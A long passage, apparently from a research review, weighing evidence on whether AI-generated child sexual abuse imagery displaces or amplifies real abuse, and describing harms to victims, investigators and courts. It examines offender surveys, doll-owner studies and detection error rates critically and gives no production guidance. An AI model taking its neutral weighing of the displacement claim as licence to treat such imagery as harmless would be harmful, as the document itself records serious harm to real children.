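| Monthly | 12.4% |
| Weekly | 5.0% |
| Nearly every time | 5.2% |

In answer to another question, 58 per cent said they were at least occasionally afraid that viewing might lead to sexual acts with a child or an adult.

Those 1,546 people are a small and unusual part of the group the survey reached. The questionnaire was opened 108,330 times, 9,282 people started it and 4,044 submitted it. The researchers then removed people who had missing answers or did not report using CSAM, leaving a sample equal to about 1.4 per cent of the times the questionnaire was opened. It was titled "Help us to help you", and the search engines offered a separate survey called "No need for help". People who were worried about their own behaviour were presumably more likely to choose the first,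 and they may also have had more to worry about. Insoll and colleagues point out that fear of discovery could have lowered the figure, so the true share might be above 42 per cent. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the figure is not a usable estimate for CSAM users as a whole.

Respondents' openness may also have affected their answers. Of those who had never told anyone about their CSAM use, 24 per cent reported seeking contact with children, compared with 60 per cent of those who had told someone close to them. People who seek contact may be more likely to confide in someone, but it seems at least as likely that people who hid their CSAM use from everyone also hid their contact-seeking from the survey.

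The researchers did not ask what the contact was for, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether respondents wanted to meet children in person. They also did not ask respondents' ages. About two-thirds had first seen such material before they turned 18, and a third had been searching for it for no more than four weeks, so some respondents may have been teenagers. If so, "contact with children" could include contact with people their own age.

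The survey also can't establish whether viewing CSAM led people to seek contact with children. It asked how often they had sought contact after viewing, but not before. Someone who had been approaching children for ten years before discovering CSAM would give the same answer as someone who had never considered it until they saw the images. The survey also had no comparison group of people with similar interests who don't view CSAM, so the 42 per cent figure could be higher or lower than it would have been for the same people without the material.

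Frequency of use was the best predictor of seeking contact with children: 23 per cent of occasional viewers had done so, compared with 61 per cent of daily viewers. That fits amplification, but it fits a common cause just as well, because people with the strongest interest would probably do more of both. Length of use is a better test of whether viewers usually build up tolerance and move on to children, since the share seeking contact should then keep rising with the years. It did not. The share was 29 per cent among people who had searched for up to four weeks, 52 per cent at one to six months, 53 per cent at a year, 41 per cent at two years and 47 per cent at five years or more. Once the researchers adjusted for frequency and other factors, only the five-year group differed reliably from the newest users, and not by much. This is some evidence against slow escalation, but it isn't conclusive,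 because anyone who escalated and went to prison would no longer be there to answer.

Respondents in contact with other CSAM users were also more likely to have sought contact with children, even after adjustment. This is consistent with the argument about approving communities, but sociable people may just contact more people of every kind.

Several of the same researchers have continued this work in *Using survey data from offenders on the Dark Web* (Lahtinen, Honkalampi and colleagues, 2026), which is based on answers from 3,782 people who were searching for CSAM on the dark web or seeking help to stop. It compares respondents who report having faced charges for sexual crimes against children, charges for sexual crimes against adults, or no charges. The comparison is useful because most of what psychologists know about CSAM users comes from people who were caught, and the uncaught may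 be quite different. The study can't show what viewing does to people, since every respondent had sought out CSAM or was trying to stop using it.

### Men in the general population

Surveys of ordinary men avoid the problem of recruiting from prisons or dark web forums. Whitten, Salter and Woodlock (2026), in *Exploring Patterns of Men's Self-Reported Sexual Behaviours, Feelings, and Interests Towards Children*, analysed anonymous answers from 4,918 men in Australia, the UK and the US, weighted to match each country's male population. Since turning 18, 3.5 per cent had deliberately viewed CSAM and 4.6 per cent had had sexual contact with someone under 18. Of the men who had viewed CSAM, 39.7 per cent also reported sexual contact, and their odds of doing so were about 19 times those of other men.

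That is a very strong association for a sample with no link to the courts. The odds ratio fell to about 6 after adjustment for the other answers, including sexual feelings towards under-18s, so a good part of the overlap reflects things viewers and contact offenders share. The remaining link could be causal, or it could come from differences that a few yes-or-no questions can't capture.

"Child" also has a broad meaning here. An 18-year-old with a 17-year-old partner would count as having had sexual contact with a child, although such a relationship is legal in the UK. The contact figure therefore combines serious abuse with relationships that most people would not call abuse, and the published percentages do not separate them.

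A larger worry is careless answering. When a behaviour is rare, a few people who tick "yes" to everything can make up much of the group that reports it. If 1 per cent of this sample had done so, those 49 men would make up most of the roughly 67 who reported both viewing CSAM and having sexual contact with a child. Whitten and colleagues removed 1,506 people who failed attention checks and another 115 who admitted to answering dishonestly, but some of the remaining answers are strange. Of the men who rated themselves at least "very likely" to abuse a child of 14 or younger if they could be sure of getting away with it, only 28 per cent said they had sexual feelings towards anyone under 18. Some people abuse children without being attracted to them, and others may deny their feelings even in an anonymous survey. Still, a gap that wide suggests a fair amount of noise, so the 39.7 per cent is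 probably less reliable than it looks.

The men who reported viewing were also more likely than others to have a partner, live with children and work with children. This seems to conflict with studies of known offenders, in which people who only view CSAM are more often single and childless than contact offenders are. The comparison groups differ, so both findings could be true. Well-connected men with families may also be better at avoiding detection, or some respondents may have answered "yes" to every question, including whether they work with children.

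Salter, Whitten and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the Demographic and Internet Use Characteristics of Technology-Facilitated Child Sex Offenders*, report that 10.9 per cent of the American men, 7.5 per cent of the Australians and 7.0 per cent of the British had committed at least one online sexual offence against a child. These offences include viewing or paying for CSAM, sexual conversations and sexual webcam contact. The figures come from the same survey, so they do not independently confirm the overlap, and any careless answers would affect them too.

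The percentages from these studies often appear side by side in public debate, although they measure quite different things:

| Who was studied | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM offenders, official records | Past contact offence | 12% |
| CSAM offenders, self-report | Past contact offence | 55% |
| People with CSAM offences only | New contact offence within five years, official records | 1.4% |
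| Dark web searchers | Sought online contact with children after viewing | 42% |
| Men in three countries who had viewed CSAM | Any sexual contact with an under-18 since turning 18 | 39.7% |

Only the 1.4 per cent figure comes from following people forward in time, and it is by far the lowest. The higher figures mostly show that the same people often view CSAM and offend against children in other ways. This makes CSAM use a useful warning sign for police and child protection workers, who can decide whom to investigate without knowing whether one behaviour causes the other. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen if the supply of images changed.

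### What carries over to synthetic imagery

The evidence about viewers probably applies best to people who already use real CSAM, an obvious group of potential AI-CSAM users. For them, it suggests that images replace contact offending only partially, if at all. Many dark web searchers reported seeking contact with children even though they could find real CSAM. It's hard to see why synthetic images would satisfy them when real ones hadn't. The best counterargument is that a generator can produce exactly what a user wants, which a fixed collection cannot, but none of these studies tests whether that makes a difference.

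Most people caught viewing recordings of real abuse do not go on to commit a known contact offence, so there is no strong reason to expect that most viewers of synthetic imagery would.

But these studies provide almost no evidence on whether synthetic imagery would replace real CSAM, which is the more modest and perhaps more plausible form of the displacement claim, because none of them measured whether people switched from one kind of image to another. They also provide little evidence about new users. Most people in the viewer studies had been willing to seek out real CSAM, while the worry about new users concerns people who would never have done so.

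The population studies apply less well to synthetic imagery. Broadband gave people pornography along with chat rooms, social networks and direct access to children, so an increase in sex crime could come from any of these. A model running on someone's own computer offers no new way to meet a child. But neither Czech magazines nor early broadband let someone turn a photograph of a neighbour's child into sexual imagery. If making pictures of a particular child strengthens a user's interest in that child, the older statistics would not show that effect.

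Most of this evidence also predates the wide availability of realistic image generators. The Czech and German comparisons end in 2007 and 2008, and Insoll and colleagues finished collecting answers in 2021. The three-country survey ran in November and December 2022, when these generators had only just become widely available. It had no separate questions about AI-CSAM, but a 2026 survey did.

Repeating the broadband studies for image generators would be difficult. Fast internet reached some places years before others, so researchers could compare places with and without it. An open-weight model can be downloaded almost anywhere on the day it comes out, so there are no places with later access to use as a comparison.

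## Direct evidence on people who use fictional or AI-generated material

In *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill (2025) of the Australian Institute of Criminology reviewed empirical research from January 2010 to March 2024 and found no studies of how offenders use AI. Only 33 studies met their criteria, and all of them were about using AI to detect abuse material or investigate offenders. The search was quick and may have missed something, but Wolbers and colleagues put the gap down to timing, since reports of people using AI to abuse children only began to appear in 2023 and researchers hadn't had time to study it.

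A little research has been published since, and some older work on fictional sexual material is also relevant. All of it addresses the question more directly than Czech crime statistics do. Its main weakness is that researchers questioned each person only once, so nobody has tracked how people's behaviour changes after they start using synthetic imagery.

### Fictional material and willingness to offend

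Lievesley and Harper (2026), in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*, ran two surveys of people attracted to children. In the first, of 265 people, more than half fantasised sexually about children every day or almost every day, and use of fictional material was fairly common. In the second, of 733 people, those who used fictional material depicting children tended to say they were more willing to commit a sexual offence against a child.

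That correlation disappeared when Lievesley and Harper controlled for other characteristics. People who were more sexually satisfied were less willing to offend, and people with more permissive attitudes to sex between adults and children were more willing.

One reading is that the material has no effect, and that people with permissive attitudes tend both to use it and to be more willing to offend. If the attitudes came first, adjusting for them correctly removes a misleading correlation. But one proposed route to amplification is that the material makes attitudes more permissive, and in that case adjusting for them removes the effect researchers are looking for.

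Suppose a survey of 400 people produced these invented results:

| | 200 users | 200 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive attitudes | 120 people, 36 willing to offend | 40 people, 12 willing to offend |
| Other attitudes | 80 people, 4 willing to offend | 160 people, 8 willing to offend |
| Everyone | 40 willing (20%) | 20 willing (10%) |

In the table, users are twice as likely as non-users to be willing to offend. But whether or not they use the material, 30 per cent of people with permissive attitudes are willing and 5 per cent of the rest are, so a model that adjusts for attitudes would show no link between use and willingness. If the users already had these attitudes when they found the material, it changed nobody. If they started out like the non-users, it made 80 of them permissive and 20 willing to offend. The table would look the same either way, so you would need to know whether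 the attitudes or the use came first.

Adjusting for sexual satisfaction could also hide a benefit of fictional material. If the material made people more satisfied, and satisfaction made them less willing to offend, the adjusted analysis would miss this protective effect. But satisfaction may not reduce willingness to offend. The two could be linked because people who are also attracted to adults may find satisfaction more easily and have less interest in offending to begin with. Woodward, Lievesley and colleagues, in *Sexual fulfilment, wellbeing and risk considerations*, also consider whether sexual fulfilment could increase risk, and argue that interventions need better evidence.

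The 2026 result is some evidence against a strong effect that doesn't work through attitudes or satisfaction. If growing tolerance alone made users much more willing to offend, some of the correlation should have remained after the adjustment.

Lievesley and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2023, but had so little data on people attracted to children that they relied mainly on related research, such as studies of adult pornography. They concluded that this research appears to show no meaningful link between fictional material and sexual aggression. The studies they describe are more mixed. In some, men who saw pornography as realistic were at higher risk of sexual aggression, though other work found this only in men already predisposed to aggression. If realism matters, research on stories, drawings and dolls could understate the effect of photorealistic AI imagery.

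### Owners of child-like dolls

Like fully synthetic imagery, a child-like sex doll is made without abusing a child. *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) compared 85 men who owned at least one with 120 men who were attracted to children but owned no sex doll, all recruited through online forums. To measure willingness to abuse, the study had participants read five scenarios of abuse and, after each, rate from 1 to 7 how aroused they would be, how likely they would be to do the same, and how much they would enjoy it. Only 79 men completed this part.

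| | Doll owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of doing the same (1–7) | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| Had sexual contact with a child under 16 | 20% (15 of 74) | 16% (16 of 102) |
| Had obtained or viewed sexual images of children | 49% (36 of 74) | 62% (63 of 101) |

Owners said they were less willing than non-owners to abuse a child, and the difference was larger than chance would usually produce. But a slightly higher share of owners said they had already had sexual contact with a child. The study included so few men that the true rate of contact among owners could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower than among non-owners to 16 points higher.

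The figures for sexual images seem to support displacement more, because fewer owners had viewed them, but chance could explain this gap too. The question also covered the whole period since the men turned 18, which for many owners would include years before they had a doll.

One of Harper and Lievesley's more worrying findings, that doll owners seemed to expect more enjoyment from abusing a child than non-owners did, is probably a statistical artefact. It came from a single model that used 20 characteristics to distinguish owners from non-owners. NTU's *Do child-like sex dolls increase or decrease the risk of harm?*, a March 2026 summary from the researchers' university, repeats it. But in the direct comparison, owners expected less enjoyment, averaging 2.37 against 3.16 for non-owners. Only 79 men had answered the questions about the scenarios, far too few for a model with 20 characteristics,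 and some of those characteristics overlapped heavily. Both problems can easily reverse the direction of a result. Another estimate from the same model implies that a one-point increase in a single score multiplies the odds of owning a doll by about 7,000, which is not believable.

The researchers' own accounts of the study also differ. The original paper reports no specific evidence that dolls protect against or encourage offending, and NTU agrees. The 2023 review treats the same data as support for a potentially cathartic effect. The original conclusion is safer because the two groups' past offending did not clearly differ.

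Another survey, described in the review *Child-like sex dolls*, asked owners how they had changed since getting a doll. They reported masturbating less and watching less pornography, and owners attracted to children reported a larger reduction in compulsive sexual behaviour than other owners. The survey does address change over time, but it relies on memory. Owners also have a reason to describe dolls as helpful when legislators are considering bans.

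Researchers often measure willingness because offences are rare and people have good reason to hide them, but willingness is a weak substitute for behaviour. Harper and Lievesley say they know of no research linking scores on their scale to actual offending. Hypothetical questions can also remove deterrents. Whitten and colleagues, for example, ruled out discovery and punishment. Two men could give the same answer and pose very different risks if one drinks heavily and lives with children.

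Questions about willingness can also miss people who have already offended. *The Prevalence and Correlates of Child Sexual Offending Behaviours and Attitudes* reports that 223 men in the same three-country survey said they had had sexual contact with someone under 18 since becoming adults. About a third of them reported no online offending, no attraction to children under 16, no concern about their sexual feelings towards children and no willingness to have sexual contact with a child of 14 or younger. Some of these may have been young men with slightly younger partners, but the questions probably also missed some men who had abused a child.

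### People who use only fictional material

The best data on people who view only fictional material come from a conference poster. Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin (2025), in *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same*, analysed anonymous answers from about 3,000 users of a darknet forum for people attracted to children. About 40 per cent said they had viewed only fictional material, which included animation and AI-generated imagery. Nearly all the rest said they had viewed real CSAM as well.

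| Self-reported behaviour | Fictional only (1,196 people) | Fictional and real (1,807 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline sexual contact with a child | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Flirting or sexual conversations with a real child | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Arrest, charge or conviction for a sexual offence | 0.8% | 3.4% |

A supporter of displacement could reasonably point to these large differences. Many people, even on a darknet forum, say they use only fictional material, and very few of them report abusing a child. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fictional material usually leads to contact offending.

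But the comparison cannot show whether fictional material leads people to real CSAM. Anyone who started with drawings and moved on to real CSAM counts as a user of both, so the fictional-only group contains only people who have not moved on. The table could look much the same even if fictional material had led half of the forum's users to real CSAM.

The groups also differed in other ways. People who also viewed real CSAM found children more attractive, held more beliefs that excuse offending and were more likely to know someone who possessed real CSAM. Any of these differences could explain why more of them had abused a child. Samithamby and colleagues suggest that they may be a higher-risk group who need help first, which is sensible whatever the cause.

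Many fictional-only users also seemed open to real material. On a five-point scale of how likely they would be to watch pornography depicting a real child, 42 per cent chose a point above the lowest, and 16 per cent chose one of the top two. These people matter most to the displacement question because fictional material might be keeping them away from real CSAM. They are also the most likely to move on to it if fictional material weakens their inhibitions. Finding out which happened would require surveying them again a few years later.

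De Roos and Willkomm (2026), in *Crossing the Line*, also found that CSAM use was associated with an interest in unconventional pornography, including sexual drawings. They suggest that such drawings may act as a "gateway medium" by normalising sexual interest in characters who look like children. The evidence for this gateway effect is thin. The paper supports it by citing an article from Culture Reframed, an advocacy group, according to the group's own page on the study. The association could equally arise because people who enjoy breaking taboos seek out both kinds of material.

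### AI-CSAM use among people searching for CSAM

The largest study to ask about AI-CSAM directly is a survey by Protect Children, a Finnish charity, for the British regulator Ofcom. The charity recruited people through dark web searches, as in the 2021 survey. The new survey ran from June 2025 to January 2026, and the analysis covers 20,592 adults. According to Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026), 29 per cent of them had viewed AI-CSAM and 10 per cent had created it.

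These figures describe the people who answered, who may not be typical of everyone searching for CSAM. In CELCIS's *Where's the harm?*, a webinar transcript, Protect Children's Valeriia Soloveva says that around 300,000 people opened the survey and nearly 50,000 started it. The researchers removed people who were under 18, admitted to answering dishonestly or had never come across CSAM, and the analysis covers about 7 per cent of those who opened the survey. Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, 35 per cent, for viewing or creating AI-CSAM, but Soloveva's description suggests that this also includes people who had only searched for it.

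According to Soloveva's webinar slides on the survey, *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, some 77 per cent of AI-CSAM viewers had seen completely AI-generated material, 64 per cent had seen altered images of real children and 64 per cent had seen material derived from existing CSAM. At most 36 per cent could therefore have seen only fully synthetic imagery, the one kind for which the argument that no child is involved has much force. Even that figure may be too high, because viewers can't always know where an image came from. In the same webinar, the IWF analyst Mariya Kraft said that the vast majority of AI images and videos her hotline sees are based on recognisable children.

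Three in five respondents were unsure whether they could tell AI-generated imagery from recordings. Some had probably viewed AI-CSAM without realising it, so the true share of viewers may be above 29 per cent. If viewers can't tell the difference, synthetic images can presumably satisfy much the same want as real ones, as the displacement claim assumes. But someone who means to view only synthetic imagery could then view real abuse by mistake.

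The survey is decent evidence that AI-CSAM does not completely replace real CSAM, at least among these people. They had viewed AI-CSAM and were still searching for CSAM, though some may have been looking for more of the synthetic kind. The survey cannot show the net effect, because someone who cut their viewing of real CSAM from ten hours a week to four after discovering AI-CSAM would give the same answer as someone who increased it from four hours to ten. Both would report viewing both kinds.

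The sample is also likely to miss the two groups that matter most. People who have switched completely to making their own synthetic images would be evidence of displacement, but they have little reason to search the dark web for real ones, so the survey would rarely reach them. It would also rarely reach new users who found an image generator on the open web and never looked for CSAM, and they might be evidence of amplification.

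Some respondents described escalation. One wrote that the novelty wears off and people then need to see real material. Another thought that AI encourages unhealthier fantasies and so makes people more likely to act on them. Researchers should take these accounts seriously because the respondents know this behaviour from experience. But the first account describes a return to real images, which is a failure of displacement and does not involve contact with a child. People whose interest in synthetic imagery never wore off would also be less likely to search the dark web and answer the survey.

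In the webinar, Soloveva goes further, saying that AI-CSAM has a very high potential to escalate into contacting children. She cites Protect Children's other research, which found a strong correlation between viewing CSAM and contacting children. Like the 2021 survey, this correlation does not establish cause and effect.

### Studies that could settle more

No responsible researcher could run the obvious experiment, which would give synthetic imagery to some randomly chosen people, withhold it from others and count later offences. In the UK, supplying the imagery would be a crime. Most of the danger would fall on children outside the study, who could not consent and would gain nothing from it. The researchers would also have to step in whenever a participant seemed likely to abuse a child, which would prevent the outcome they were trying to measure.

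Harper and Lievesley suggest studying the controlled use of dolls in therapy, which would avoid some of these problems where dolls are legal. Neither this study nor the treatment study that Lievesley and colleagues propose could test unsupervised use.

A trial could instead recruit people who use both AI-CSAM and real CSAM, and randomly offer some of them therapy to help them stop using AI-CSAM. If AI-CSAM had been displacing real CSAM, some of those who gave it up might use more real material. Therapy should also reduce the use of real material, so an increase would be strong evidence of displacement. A decrease would be harder to interpret, because people might have learned to control their urges.

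Treatment services could also learn a lot without a trial by asking about synthetic and real imagery separately at each appointment. Some already collect most of the data needed. *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld* describes 117 minors who sought help and reported how often, and for how many minutes, they had used CSAM in the previous two weeks. With repeated answers, researchers could see whether each person's use of real CSAM rose or fell after they started using more AI-CSAM. This would control for lasting differences between people, such as the strength of their sexual interest in children, but not for temporary influences, such as a stressful month that made someone use more of both.

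Such a study would have to be very large to detect an effect on contact offences. Among people with only CSAM offences, the recorded five-year rate of new contact offences is 1.4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall by half, to 0.7 per cent, researchers would need about 3,300 people in each group. New CSAM offences are more common, at 4.8 per cent, so detecting a fall by half would take about 940 people in each group. Researchers could therefore find out whether AI-CSAM replaces real CSAM well before they could find out whether it prevents abuse in person.

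Police records could provide numbers on that scale. When police seize a device, the dates on its files can show whether its owner started with synthetic or real material. Researchers could link this to later convictions and compare people with similar records who had collected different kinds of imagery. This would be much better than dark web surveys, including the one by Lahtinen and colleagues, which relies on what anonymous people admit about their charges. But it would cover only people who get caught. Police would also need to tell synthetic files from real ones, and they may search more thoroughly when they already suspect someone of abusing a child.

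Changes in the law could help researchers estimate the effect of a ban if they take effect in different places at different times. Suppose recorded contact offences fell by 5 per cent in places with a new ban and by 3 per cent in places without one. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the ban reduced offences by about 2 per cent. Researchers would have to count only contact offences, because making more images illegal creates more image offences to record.

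A ban on AI-CSAM can show whether the imagery displaces or amplifies harm only if it changes what people view, which is far from certain. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that sexual deepfakes, mostly of women, persisted despite regulation and action by platforms. If a ban on AI-CSAM had equally little effect on its use, contact offences would stay the same whether the imagery displaced harm or amplified it.

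Laws against child-like dolls are hard to study for a different reason. Lievesley and colleagues note that individual US states have begun to introduce such laws, which creates the staggered timing that researchers need. But so few people own these dolls that even a large effect on owners would probably not show up in a state's crime figures. AI-CSAM has many more users, so a ban that reduced its use would be easier to study, but researchers would need to start measuring that use before the law changed.

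## Harm that does not depend on what viewers do next

AI-CSAM can hurt children whether or not its viewers go on to abuse anyone, so even a study that settled its effect on contact offences would leave out some of the harm. Children can suffer when someone turns their pictures into sexual imagery, and investigators can lose time working out which files show real abuse. There is much stronger evidence that these harms occur than there is about how severe they are.

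### Survivors, child actors and classmates

The IWF describes a survivor it calls Olivia, now in her 20s, who was sexually abused by someone she trusted between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained custom models on the recordings of her abuse and offered the models as free downloads. IWF analysts know the faces of many victims, so their account is strong evidence that people make new imagery of survivors, though it is unclear how many are affected.

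Altered imagery also harms children with no history of abuse. The IWF presents the former child actor Mara Wilson as a victim of AI-CSAM and quotes her description of the experience as "losing control of one's own narrative". But according to the headline of her Guardian article, AI is putting "others" through her nightmare, which suggests that her own case predates the technology. If so, this type of harm is older than image generators, which have mainly made it quick and easy to inflict.

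Undressing apps have brought synthetic sexual abuse imagery into schools. The IWF cites a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims and 11 boys were suspected of making or sharing the images. In Romania, one student targeted 11 classmates. In South Korea in 2024, thousands of sexual deepfakes circulated in networks that covered more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military, and over 80 per cent of the people police arrested were teenagers. These cases show that a few users can harm many children, but not how common this is.

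Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, about 5 per cent of those they invited. Of these, 6.4 per cent said someone had shared sexual images of them without consent before they turned 18, and 26 per cent of this group said AI was involved. That is about 1.7 per cent of the whole sample, or some 31 people. The definition of AI included chatbots and altered voices, so some of these cases may not have involved a fabricated image. But the question missed images that their makers never shared, and the researchers counted "don't know" as no AI involvement.

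The survey by Cubitt and colleagues found too small a difference between boys and girls to show which sex is more at risk of AI-related image sharing. It had happened to about 1.9 per cent of the boys surveyed and 1.5 per cent of the girls, or roughly 18 boys and 13 girls. Cubitt and colleagues base their conclusion that AI-facilitated abuse disproportionately targets boys on the share of image-sharing cases that involved AI, which was 37.5 per cent for boys and 19.7 per cent for girls, but fewer boys had had images shared in the first place. Girls appear in 97 per cent of the AI images for which IWF analysts recorded a sex, but many images that pupils pass around a school would never reach the IWF's hotline.

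A 2021 Australian study put non-consensual sharing at 7.6 per cent, so AI has not visibly raised the total. Differences between the two surveys could hide a modest increase, and the 2026 respondents spent most of their childhood without these tools.

The cases also seemed to cluster among friends. Of the respondents who had a friend with an AI-related experience, about 30 per cent had had one themselves, with a margin of error running from 16 to 44 per cent. This pattern would fit one pupil making images of several people in the same circle. Even with that uncertainty, a school that finds one victim has good reason to check on the victim's friends.

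### Where the 1.2 million figure comes from

The most widely quoted estimate is that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in a single year. It comes from UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), a statement based on a research project that UNICEF runs with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network of groups against child sexual exploitation. The project surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. Researchers multiplied the share in each country who said this had happened to them by the number of children there who use the internet.

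In some countries the share was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. Even with perfect random sampling, the true share could be anywhere from about 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. In a country with 10 million internet-using children of that age, that range is 280,000 to 520,000 victims.

UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) gives a figure of over 1.1 million for nine countries, but it is a later report from the same project, so it is not independent confirmation. Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan are by far the most populous of the nine, so the total probably depends mainly on answers from about 3,000 children there. Children can't report images they have never heard about, which would make the estimate too low. Some may also have been wrong about how an image was made. The estimate seems reasonable as an order of magnitude for these countries, but it is not a global total.

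### Fabricated images and extortion

In the usual form of sexual extortion, a criminal poses as a peer, persuades the child to swap nude pictures, and then threatens to send the child's pictures to friends and family unless the child pays. With a fabricated picture, the criminal can make the same threat to a child who never sent one.

The best British figures come from Report Remove, a confidential service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, through which under-18s can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down or blocked. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026), reports with suspected faked imagery have more than doubled in pace:

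| Reports with suspected faked imagery | All of 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 397 | 420 |
| Confirmed as illegal | 221 | 268 |

Here "faked" means that the child believed the imagery was fake. Analysts confirm that it is illegal but not that it is artificial, and the category includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. A child ashamed of having sent a real picture may also find it easier to call it fake.

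Part of the increase may come from greater use of the service. The IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* counts 1,894 reports in 2025, up 66 per cent on 2024, and attributes the rise partly to work with police and schools to publicise the service. Faked imagery featured in 21 per cent of the 2025 reports. To tell whether that share is growing, you would also need the total number of reports for early 2026.

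Extortion is clearly common among these children. In 2025, 394 of the 1,175 confirmed reports contained signs of it, and boys made 98 per cent of those reports. The IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* reports that the 2026 count has already passed the 2025 total. But the hotline counts extortion and faked imagery separately. Even if all 221 confirmed reports with suspected fakes had involved extortion, the other 173 extortion reports would have involved only pictures that the child did not describe as faked. Analysts say that offenders can now fabricate explicit images of children who shared nothing sexual. The analysts' contact with victims makes this credible, but how often it happens is much less certain.

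### What is known about the effects on victims

Most of the evidence that child-protection organisations cite about AI imagery is testimony. The IWF relays the account of Megan, a survivor abused more than a decade ago. She feared that people would use AI to make new scenes from her images, and that these might falsely suggest she had enjoyed the abuse. Such scenes would do a distinct harm, because the original recordings at least show what happened. A young woman from Montenegro told UNICEF Innocenti that she opened a message during a school break and found her own face on someone else's body. The NSPCC, the British children's charity that runs Childline, says that children who call the helpline about faked images are often frightened and ashamed.

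These accounts leave little doubt that the images can cause serious distress, but they can't show how many victims recover quickly or how the distress compares with that caused by real images.

Older research provides figures, but for survivors whose abuse was recorded. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70 per cent of these survivors lived in constant fear of being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30 per cent had already been recognised. Two-thirds named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of trauma. The fear of recognition probably carries over to altered imagery, since it depends on the face rather than on how the image was made. The survey also found that 87 per cent had suffered further harm, such as stalking, blackmail or renewed abuse, but that figure is weak evidence about children who have not been abused in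 person.

UNICEF Innocenti also reports that children who had suffered any technology-facilitated sexual abuse were four times as likely as their peers to self-harm and four times as likely to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour. That category ranges from unwanted sexual messages to blackmail, and AI imagery would account for only a small part of it. The abuse may not have caused the whole difference, since criminals may target children who are already isolated or unhappy. Cubitt and colleagues cite research by Flynn and colleagues that linked digitally altered sexual imagery to a higher risk of several kinds of victimisation, so a study of AI imagery would need to separate its effects from those of other abuse.

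All of this concerns children who know about the images. Someone who makes a picture of a neighbour's child and never shares it may cause no distress. Many people would still say he has wronged the child, and the child faces a risk that the picture will get out, but surveys of victims cannot measure either the wrong or the risk. They also miss many victims who tell no one. In the Australian survey, 35 per cent of those who had experienced any kind of online sexual victimisation had told no one else.

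### Investigators' time and missed victims

When police find a recording of an unknown child being abused, they try to identify and protect that child. Realistic synthetic imagery can lead them to search for someone who does not exist. It can also lead them to dismiss a real recording as artificial, leaving the child with the abuser. When new pictures of a known survivor appear, investigators may have to establish whether someone has abused her again or the pictures are synthetic.

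The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says that telling synthetic images from real ones takes significant time and delays help for children in immediate danger. It gives no hours or case counts, and it cites an anti-trafficking charity's web page and a 2023 report from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. UNICEF also says that police face significant challenges. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with measurements.

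NCMEC staff labelled many times more files as AI-generated than companies had flagged, so NCMEC seems to have done most of the sorting. Operation Cumberland, which Europol supported in 2025, targeted a group that distributed fully synthetic CSAM. It involved authorities in 19 countries, identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. This work of enforcing the law against synthetic imagery is separate from the time officers lose when they mistake such imagery for a recording.

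Software can help sort AI-generated files from real recordings, but its mistakes matter a great deal while AI-generated files are rare. Suppose police receive 10,000 new files, of which 100 are AI-generated, roughly the share among images the IWF confirmed in 2025. A hypothetical detector catches 95 of those 100 but also labels 2 per cent of the real recordings, or 198 files, as AI-generated. Two-thirds of the 293 files it labels as AI-generated would then show real abuse. If half the 10,000 files were AI-generated, only about 2 per cent of those labelled AI-generated would be real, but that would still be 100 recordings of actual children.

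The IWF takes the more cautious approach. Its analysts record a file as AI-generated only if the source or the file's metadata indicates it, and otherwise treat it as a photograph. This makes them less likely to overlook a real child, but some of the children police then search for may not exist. The problem will grow as synthetic files become more common. If half of the unknown children in a team's caseload were artificial and nobody could tell which, the team would spend about half its tracing effort on them.

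### The claim that a real recording is artificial

Lawyers use the term "deepfake defence" for a defendant's claim that real evidence is fake. In an abuse case, he might say that software generated a real video of his crime and that it shows no real child. Even if the court rejects the claim, prosecutors may have to spend time and money disproving it.

The claim that a real recording is AI-generated is more a predicted problem than a documented one. The IWF acknowledges that such arguments are currently limited in AI-CSAM cases, although courts already see disputes about synthetic media in general. In many cases prosecutors can answer the claim well, for example by identifying the child or by matching the file's fingerprint to one that a hotline recorded before realistic generators existed. The claim is harder to disprove when the recording is new and nobody has identified the victim.

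How much a defendant gains by claiming that imagery is AI-generated depends on the law. In the UK, where a realistic AI image counts as a photograph, the claim would not excuse possession, but it could still cast doubt on a video offered as proof of a contact offence. Where fully synthetic imagery is legal, the claim could defeat a possession charge.

### Fully synthetic imagery from a model trained on no abuse images

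The claim that AI-CSAM is harmless is most plausible for pictures that depict no real child and come from a model trained on no abuse images. Some widely used models were trained on abuse images. Pictures that meet both conditions would not add to Olivia's or Megan's suffering, and no child would find their own face in one at school. The model would still have learned what children look like from ordinary photographs. The parents of those children might reasonably object, but if no output resembles any particular child, it is hard to see how using the photographs this way would hurt one.

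Extortion would mostly disappear too, since nobody can threaten to expose a child who doesn't exist. A criminal could still use a picture of an invented teenager to win a real teenager's trust, though.

UNICEF argues that even imagery without an identifiable victim normalises the sexual exploitation of children and increases demand for abusive content. That may be right, but it is a version of the amplification claim.

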